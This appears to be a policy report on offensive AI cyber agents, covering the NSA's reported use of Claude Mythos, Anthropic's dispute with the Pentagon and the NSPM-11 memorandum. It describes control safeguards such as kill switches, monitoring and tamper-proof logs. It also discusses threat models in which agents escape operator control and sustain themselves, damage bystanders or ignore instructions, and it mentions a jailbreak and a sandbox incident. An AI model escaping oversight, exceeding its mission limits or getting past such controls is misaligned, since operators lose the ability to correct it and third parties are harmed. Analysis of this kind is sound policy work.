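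Several researchers think the risk is too great. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats was "incredibly dangerous", given the known ways current AI fails. Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would presumably object to far milder programs.

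The other two experts cited in Bot Mutiny raise narrower problems. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, worries that an agent could cause damage on the way to its target. If an adversary ran its operations through a hijacked computer at an American water utility, for example, an agent could hit the right target but disable the utility in the process. William Marcellino of RAND thinks AI lacks the knowledge of the world that tells a soldier when an action is a bad idea. If the software around the model is badly built, the agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody intended.

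The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a report in May on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which would run operations by themselves at the level of a sophisticated criminal group and perhaps an intelligence agency. The report says operators could lose control through misalignment, interference by an adversary, or failures that spread among several agents. It also warns that an agent could accidentally disrupt computers linked to nuclear command, leaving little time to prevent escalation. In the most extreme scenario, agents escape and sustain themselves. The researchers consider this unlikely for early systems, so it is probably not a reason to reject ECHOTRIBBLE's first prototype.

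Commanders have their own reasons to want a weapon they can control. An agent that hits the wrong machine may reveal the operation, lose access that took months to gain, or interfere with another American unit. Suppose a network has 10,000 devices and 10 are legitimate targets. An agent that recognizes all 10 but mistakes 1% of the others for targets would attack about 100 wrong devices, or about 10 of every 11 it attacks. Such an agent is dangerous and nearly useless as a weapon, so a competent buyer should reject it.

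This argument is strong, and Griffin's requirements support it. But OpenAI also wanted its models to stay in their sandbox and took steps to keep them there, so wanting control doesn't guarantee it. A commander's interests also don't cover every kind of harm. If an agent completes its mission unnoticed but damages a law firm's computers on the way, the harm falls on the firm, and the Army may never find out. The requirement has to include protection for bystanders, because an agent can succeed at its mission without protecting them.

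### Private operators and the proposed guardrails

In August 2026, a presidential national security memorandum directed the government to create a program in which authorized private companies conduct surveillance and disruptive cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans. The program excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under a foreign government's direction. It is to assume that a group has no connection to a government unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show one.

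The memorandum does not explicitly exclude AI agents. Just Security infers that the administration is probably open to them, given the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies and reports that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. That is plausible, but the memorandum does not confirm it.

The memorandum does bar companies from carrying out operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to reach the level that international law treats as a use of force or an armed attack. Just Security notes that it is hard to keep an operation below that level. An autonomous agent makes this harder, because the person who approves the mission has to predict the effects of choices the agent has not yet made.

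The article proposes eight guardrails for any AI agents used in the program:

- realistic testing on secure simulated networks before use
- confidential certification by senior officials and political leaders, with the decision and the reasons for it going to Congress
- real-time monitoring
- built-in means to restrict an agent or shut it down
- logs that nobody can tamper with
- a narrower set of permitted targets
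- stronger penalties for companies that break the terms or act carelessly
- stricter reporting when an agent exceeds its limits

These were written for private companies, but most would suit ECHOTRIBBLE too. The narrower target list is probably the easiest to adopt because it needs no advance in AI, and it would reduce the damage if everything else failed. Reporting to Congress would also be valuable, because officials would have to report refusals as well as approvals, and a committee could see whether anyone had ever judged an agent too dangerous to use.

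The agents the Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE are harder to monitor and shut down because they must communicate little and sometimes work where contact is impossible. The Army would have to either restrict agents to places where it can reach them or accept limits set in advance. The proposals don't address this conflict, perhaps because a company pursuing online criminals would rarely encounter a disconnected military system.

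The simulated network used for testing needs strong containment, because the Hugging Face incident happened during a test. The article doesn't say who should run the tests or what score an agent must reach. If the agency that wants the weapon tests it and its own leaders certify the result, Congress gets its assessment from people who benefit from approval. An outside tester with security clearance and the power to report directly to the committees would fix much of this problem without publishing secrets.

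Just Security would allow officials to adjust the guardrails as methods for controlling and aligning AI improve, whereas Eubank would reduce them as his agents learn. The difference matters because an agent can compile a clean record while the methods for controlling it stay weak, especially if its tasks have been easy. For an offensive agent, the safer rule would require both a good record under realistic conditions and evidence that operators can still limit the damage when the agent makes a mistake.

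## Claude Mythos at the National Security Agency

When Army Cyber Command began looking for offensive AI agents in June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) had already been using Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest hacking models, for weeks. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. The NSA spies on foreign communications and networks but also helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, so it can use such a model for both attack and defense.

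### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Mythos on April 7 as a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, so it gave the model to organizations that could fix important software before that happened. These organizations included 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others.

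Limited access was the main safeguard against misuse. Anthropic said it still had to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less risky model. It published a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the company's first for a model that was not commercially available.

Anthropic's safety policy had no hacking threshold, so the company had to rely on its own judgment of the test results. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main worry was that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one.

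In the April announcement, Anthropic also disclosed that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, and argued that such capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The company was treating the same ability as both a danger and a national advantage before anyone reported that the NSA had the model.

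### What the tests measured

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models in two ways. The first test used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full exploit.

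For the second test, the researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 only once and never went higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

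To search for unknown flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked Mythos, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, and another copy then checked whether the reported flaws were real and important. Human contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs in that search cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen other problems.

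Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found because developers had not yet fixed them, so outsiders could not check most of its claims. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found that Mythos was a step up from earlier models. According to a summary on the blog AppSec Adventures (2026), Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

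Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results left some doubt about how useful Mythos would be against a well-protected foreign network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concluded from the institute's April tests that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, reports skeptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it does not show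 that the model was harmless or of little use to a spy agency.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any developer that makes a model much better at programming will probably also make it much better at hacking, and an agency that wants a model that can hack will have several suppliers.

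### From scanning software to attacking networks

On April 16, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing federal use of Mythos. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA already had it. One source said the agency was among the organizations with access that Anthropic had not named. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was meanwhile trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply-chain risk". It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, though most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

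In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, citing unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency, helping it use the model and customize it for "specialized applications". According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting with active operations, but they expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China and Iran.

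Other accounts of the same report differ on how far the NSA had gone in using Mythos offensively. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* treats offensive use as under way. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for vulnerabilities, and had only begun to explore offensive operations. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) calls the model's role in offensive missions unconfirmed.

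The clearest later account also describes use that was not yet routine. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defenses of US military networks and look for potential weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Current and former officials said that critical tests were under way to determine whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, an ability the British tests had left in doubt.

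"Experimental" may understate this work. If the NSA was looking for weaknesses in live foreign networks, it was already carrying out reconnaissance, the first stage of the cyber kill chain. It could instead have been testing Mythos on replicas of those networks, and the published accounts do not show which it was doing. They support the conclusion that the NSA was developing Mythos for offense with its maker's help, but not that Mythos had broken into a foreign network.

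Contractors often work inside intelligence agencies, so the embedded engineers are weak evidence of anything unusual, but their presence suggests that Anthropic knew in general what the agency wanted from the model. The company's 2024 exception for government agencies still banned malicious cyber operations. If the Financial Times report is right, either the NSA has different terms or Anthropic does not count authorized government hacking as malicious. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) says the agency has "carveouts" with the company but does not describe them.

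### The test on classified US systems

A more dramatic story, about the NSA's defensive work, came in June from Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that the model needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist repeated the remark, and it spread widely online.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports a correction from The Economist's defense editor. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work was part of a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack an organization's systems to find flaws before an enemy does.

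An official gave the Associated Press a similar account, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. The official said that intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours. Constantin points out that finding a flaw within hours is different from exploiting it that quickly, and the official did not say that Mythos had exploited any flaws that quickly.

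The correction rules out an attack from outside but doesn't show how well Mythos did. Testers in a red-team exercise may really break in, so Warner could have been wrong about the circumstances and partly right about the result. The public has only Warner's secondhand account and statements from unnamed officials. Neither account gives the number of systems, the access Mythos started with or how much help it had. The British institute and Anthropic specified all three for at least some of their tests.

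Even the cautious version is a good argument for giving the NSA the model. If Mythos can find flaws in classified networks within hours, a rival's model may soon do the same, and the agency needs to fix those flaws first. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefense, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

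### Why parts of the NSA lost access

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to vetted organizations in June. It also offered the public Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. Days later, the administration imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Masnick (2026), writing on the blog Techdirt, reports that the administration acted because Amazon had alerted the government to a jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals.

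The order targeted foreigners, including some of the engineers who had developed the model, but it also affected Americans at the NSA. The agency told some analysts that they would lose access to Mythos 5. One of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

The official who corrected Warner's story gave a more specific reason for the red teams' loss of access, saying that their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. That program had started with Mythos Preview, an earlier version, so the two explanations are not fully consistent. Different parts of the NSA may have had separate permissions, in which case the red teams could have lost a defensive tool while colleagues kept an older version for other work. Neither explanation says that anyone decided the NSA had used Mythos unsafely.

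The administration lifted the ban about two weeks after imposing it, without publicly explaining why. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not say which ones it had. By then the Pentagon had almost finished removing Anthropic's other products from military systems, but the NSA could still use Mythos. One recently departed senior official said stopping its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

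### Did the restriction work?

One reading of these events is that Anthropic's precaution worked. The company found a dangerous ability, kept the model from most people and gave defenders time to fix their software. Even after access expanded to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, it was still limited to a selected group. Anthropic did supply the model to a lawful government agency, but it had never promised to keep the model from governments.

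OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says, however, that unauthorized users reached the model through a third-party contractor. This is a failure of access control, but it does not implicate the NSA.

The NSA had Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, which is also odd if defense was the priority. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model but not given it access. CISA got full access only around June 10, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

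This looks like a preference for military use, but there are other explanations. The administration had been cutting CISA's capacity, and Axios could not tell whether turmoil at the agency had slowed CISA's efforts to get the model. The White House had also not told agencies how they could use Mythos, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*.

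The other reading is that officials took Anthropic's warning as a sign of military value, and their behavior partly fits this. A former official said that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realized it had barred itself from what might be the most powerful new cyberweapon in history. The NSA then kept a product that the rest of the department was removing.

The NSA seems to have been responding to Mythos's capability, which Anthropic's tests had revealed. The decision to withhold the model probably did not alert the government to its value, since Anthropic was already talking to officials when it announced the restriction. The NSA would probably have wanted Mythos even if everyone could buy it, because Kosiba wants all the models, including publicly released ones.

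The restriction could still make Mythos more valuable to the NSA. A tool for finding unknown flaws gives an attacker a greater advantage when rivals don't have it and targets haven't used it to repair their systems. US officials believed the United States was about six months ahead of China, and a public release would have given Chinese users immediate access to the model. Project Glasswing had the opposite effect, because the NSA could no longer exploit the flaws its members fixed in updated software.

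The case is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the argument about inverted thresholds. Anthropic's finding led to caution about public access, which continued after the NSA got the model. The finding led to no publicly known caution about offensive use by a government, because the restriction was about who could have Mythos, and the NSA was allowed to have it. A rule about which operations Mythos may carry out, and how closely people must supervise them, would address the risk of offensive government use.

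### Which safeguards cover the NSA?

Access limits are the only safeguard Anthropic is publicly known to have applied to every organization using Mythos Preview, including the NSA. Much less is publicly known about how the agency runs the model.

| Safeguard | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Anthropic selected the organizations | Which NSA staff may use Mythos, and for what |
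| Output filters | Anthropic was still developing them in April | Whether any apply to the NSA's versions |
| Human review | Kosiba says people check that AI use is legal | Whether a person approves each step of an intrusion |
| Monitoring | Anthropic engineers reportedly work inside the NSA | Whether Anthropic or anyone outside the agency sees the logs |
| Ability to stop the model | Some staff lost access to Mythos 5 in June | Whether operators can halt it during an operation |
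| Protection from theft | No details about the NSA's versions | Where the NSA's versions run and who secures them |

Kosiba said that AI use at the NSA would "always require that human to double-, triple-check" compliance with the law. He was talking about AI in general, and about surveillance law and internal rules. A lawyer can confirm that a target is legal without knowing whether the model will stay on that target. For an offensive operation, the agency would also need control safeguards such as the kill switch and complete record of actions that the Army specified for Project Griffin.

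Who can provide these safeguards depends on where the model runs. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a service the company controls or installing a version inside a government system. Anthropic could in principle monitor use of its own service and cut it off. On a classified network, the NSA would probably have to do both itself, and the public would be unlikely to find out if it did so badly. The June cutoff suggests that people outside the agency could still end some of its access, but withdrawing an analyst's permission is much easier than stopping an agent that is already inside a foreign network.

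As far as is publicly known, Anthropic and the British institute tested the model only before the NSA's changes. New training or tools could make the customized versions more capable, remove refusals or change how they behave when they meet an obstacle. The embedded engineers may have repeated the safety tests, but neither Anthropic nor the NSA has published any results.

It is also unclear what happens to the flaws Mythos finds for the NSA. Anthropic normally reports a flaw to the people who maintain the software and publishes details within 135 days. An agency planning an intrusion may prefer to keep the flaw secret, even if American hospitals use the same software. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but there is no public record of how many of Mythos's findings have gone through it or how many the NSA has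 kept secret.

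## NSPM-11 and the Anthropic dispute: safeguards as contract terms

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's products from most of its systems because the company refused to drop two limits from its terms of use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute led to two court rulings with opposite results. While the cases were pending, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, including what they may accept from AI suppliers.

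### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026) had set out what it wanted from AI companies in a strategy that Hegseth issued on January 9. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Commanders often make such trade-offs, since people can also die while waiting for better equipment. But Hegseth did not say how badly aligned a system would have to be before using it became riskier than waiting.

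This judgment led to several purchasing rules. Vendors must be able to get their latest models into military use within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also ordered the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes testing and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles, though the order could also mean removing obstacles to testing.

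The strategy's main projects report every month on how fast they deploy AI. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects missions. The published text has no similar measure of errors or how quickly an operator can stop a system. A safeguard that slows a tool down therefore worsens a project's results on the measures that decide its budget, and preventing an accident doesn't improve them unless the accident would have spoiled a mission.

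Hegseth also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under the model requirement, a written purchasing rule, a misuse safeguard counts against a model. That is better evidence than anything in the Army or NSA cases that safeguards come to count as defects, but the rule applies only to usage policies, not to protections against theft or loss of control.

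### Two limits on Claude

The fullest public account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for that work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had therefore accepted government hacking in principle. This makes the NSA's reported use of Mythos less surprising, although the NSA's terms are not public.

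In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million staff access to leading models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had a different reason for keeping each restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This is almost the reverse of a danger threshold, because the company was warning that its model was not capable enough. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey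 the law does not resolve the first surveillance concern, which is about what the law still permits.

Both limits existed only as contract terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read its scores, so the Pentagon could have broken either limit without Anthropic finding out.

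The Pentagon denied wanting to do what the limits forbade. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, the limits would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time, and the argument was mostly about who had the power to set them.

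Hegseth made that point himself when he met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implies that Claude is too risky to use, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too important to lose.

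Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

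Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behavior during a military operation, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer could reasonably object to having to make that call during an operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

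### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. The California case concerned Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond in advance.

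By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations. The government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss hidden changes.

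But the ruling gave AI companies no right to impose limits on the military. The California court treated the Pentagon as free to buy from whichever vendor it liked. Lin found that the punishment beyond the loss of the contract was illegal.

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress assigned cases under that law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage the purchase of vital technology during a war.

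On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble. When the company said it had no remote kill switch, the majority answered that it shapes Claude's behavior when training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

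They also disagreed with Lin about why the government acted. In their view, Hegseth excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. They had "no quarrel" with her reading of Section 3252, a narrower statute than the one before them.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as requiring deliberate subversion and deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that the company's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

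The majority's argument about training could matter well beyond the two limits. Every developer uses training to shape how its models behave, including to teach them to refuse criminal requests and stay within an assigned task. A vendor could therefore worry that a new safety measure in its next version might count as manipulation if it stopped the model from doing something the Pentagon wanted. The court did not decide that question, and the case involved a company that had openly refused a contract term. Even so, a cautious vendor might seek the customer's approval for its safety training first.

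The ruling may be overturned. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

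### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, between the appeals court's hearing and its decision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", so the policy is clearly superiority-driven. It has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay.
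- **Adaptation:** agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them rigorously.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

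The assurance pillar also contains the main rule on vendors. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the four pillars. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to test a model or meet an operational need, but must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

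The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reads this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may well apply it that way, but the text is narrower. The rule on vendors concerns the power to disable or alter a system, which a contract term does not give a company. On the facts in the California case, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had it, so Claude Gov seems to have met the rule already. An agency that wanted to end a contract over usage limits alone would have a better argument under the adoption pillar, where it could call the limits an unnecessary barrier.

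The government, like vendors, can cut off a tool. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 later in June because of the administration's own export controls.

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum that the White House (2024) issued under President Biden. The older document already treated military advantage as an aim, praising earlier inventions such as radar as ways to gain "a decisive edge". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the difference as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

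The two memorandums also differ in who does the testing. Under Biden's, a civilian body in the Commerce Department led voluntary tests of new models before release, while the NSA assessed hacking risks and the Energy Department assessed nuclear risks, according to DigiAlps' *Biden Administration Issues National Security Guidance on Developing Trusted AI for Security*. NSPM-11 assigns the Commerce Department no role and has defense and intelligence leaders, including the NSA's director, draw up standard methods for testing national security AI. The two kinds of test have different purposes, however, and Trump dealt with unreleased models in a separate executive order three days earlier.

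### Misuse, security and control

Misuse safeguards have weakened the most. The Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026, about two months before the deadline for the "any lawful use" clause. If those agreements follow the January strategy, the companies cannot forbid lawful military uses in their terms, and their only remaining misuse safeguards are those built into the model or the software around it.

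OpenAI seems to have chosen something like this when it announced a Pentagon deal on February 27. According to a leaked internal memo described in the California ruling, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". A working technical safeguard could restrain a user more than Anthropic's terms did, since those terms depended on the Pentagon to obey them. Whether OpenAI's safety layer does so would depend on what it blocks and who can switch it off.

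The government also had a fair complaint about technical filters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Disease researchers have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming if a stranger asked them. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to allow suitable use, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Adjusting a filter for one agency is a much smaller step than promising in advance to allow every lawful use.

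NSPM-11 keeps some limits on misuse, such as the ban on unlawful surveillance, but puts commanders and agency heads in charge of them. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The text supports part of that criticism, since it repeats duties that agencies already had under the law and ends with the usual clause making it unenforceable in court.

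Security safeguards have gained government support. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American models. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, employee vetting and better data center protection. It also covers distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. In his memorandum condemning Anthropic, Michael also called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation".

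This makes sense because theft of a model ends the advantage it provides, and protecting the model hardly hinders operators. But the partnerships are voluntary, and NSPM-11 also creates more copies to protect. It requires agencies to make the best models broadly available and to set up exchanges for sharing models and data across separate secure networks.

NSPM-11 is more demanding than the January strategy on control safeguards. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. It orders agencies to prioritize research on both. A president who saw such safeguards only as a burden is unlikely to have ordered this research, so the memorandum is good evidence against the broad form of the claim about defects.

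NSPM-11's weakness is that it contains no numbers. One agency could demand a kill switch like Project Griffin's, while another could accept a daily report and a promise to fix any problems. The memorandum also does not name a level of ability at which an agency must either stop using a system or add protections before continuing.

NSPM-11 also changes who may disable the system. An operator must be able to correct it, but the vendor must not be able to shut it off. This restriction has a sound military reason, because an enemy might break into a vendor's remote switch, or a vendor might use it during a dispute. But the rule also removes an independent check. If a company learns from its other customers that a model has begun ignoring instructions in long tasks, it can fix or withdraw the model for everyone else, but it needs approval before it changes the government's copy. A contract could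 reduce the danger by requiring the company to report such problems at once and an official to answer within hours. NSPM-11 allows such a term but doesn't require it.

Testing takes more time than any other control. If evaluating a new model takes six weeks, the model misses the Pentagon's 30-day target however well it performs. Officials could start earlier by getting the model before its public release, or they could test less. NSPM-11 should take priority over the January strategy because it is newer and comes from the president, but it requires both rigorous testing and access without delay, and doesn't specify which to give up when there isn't time for both. The strategy puts speed first, and its Barrier Removal Board can waive tests that no statute requires.

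### The rules for autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. On July 24, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for clearer definitions. By early December, there was no public sign of a new version of the directive.

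The existing version of the directive dates from 2023. According to a Department of Defense summary, its main conditions are that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a weapon must have shown that it performs reliably under realistic conditions. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

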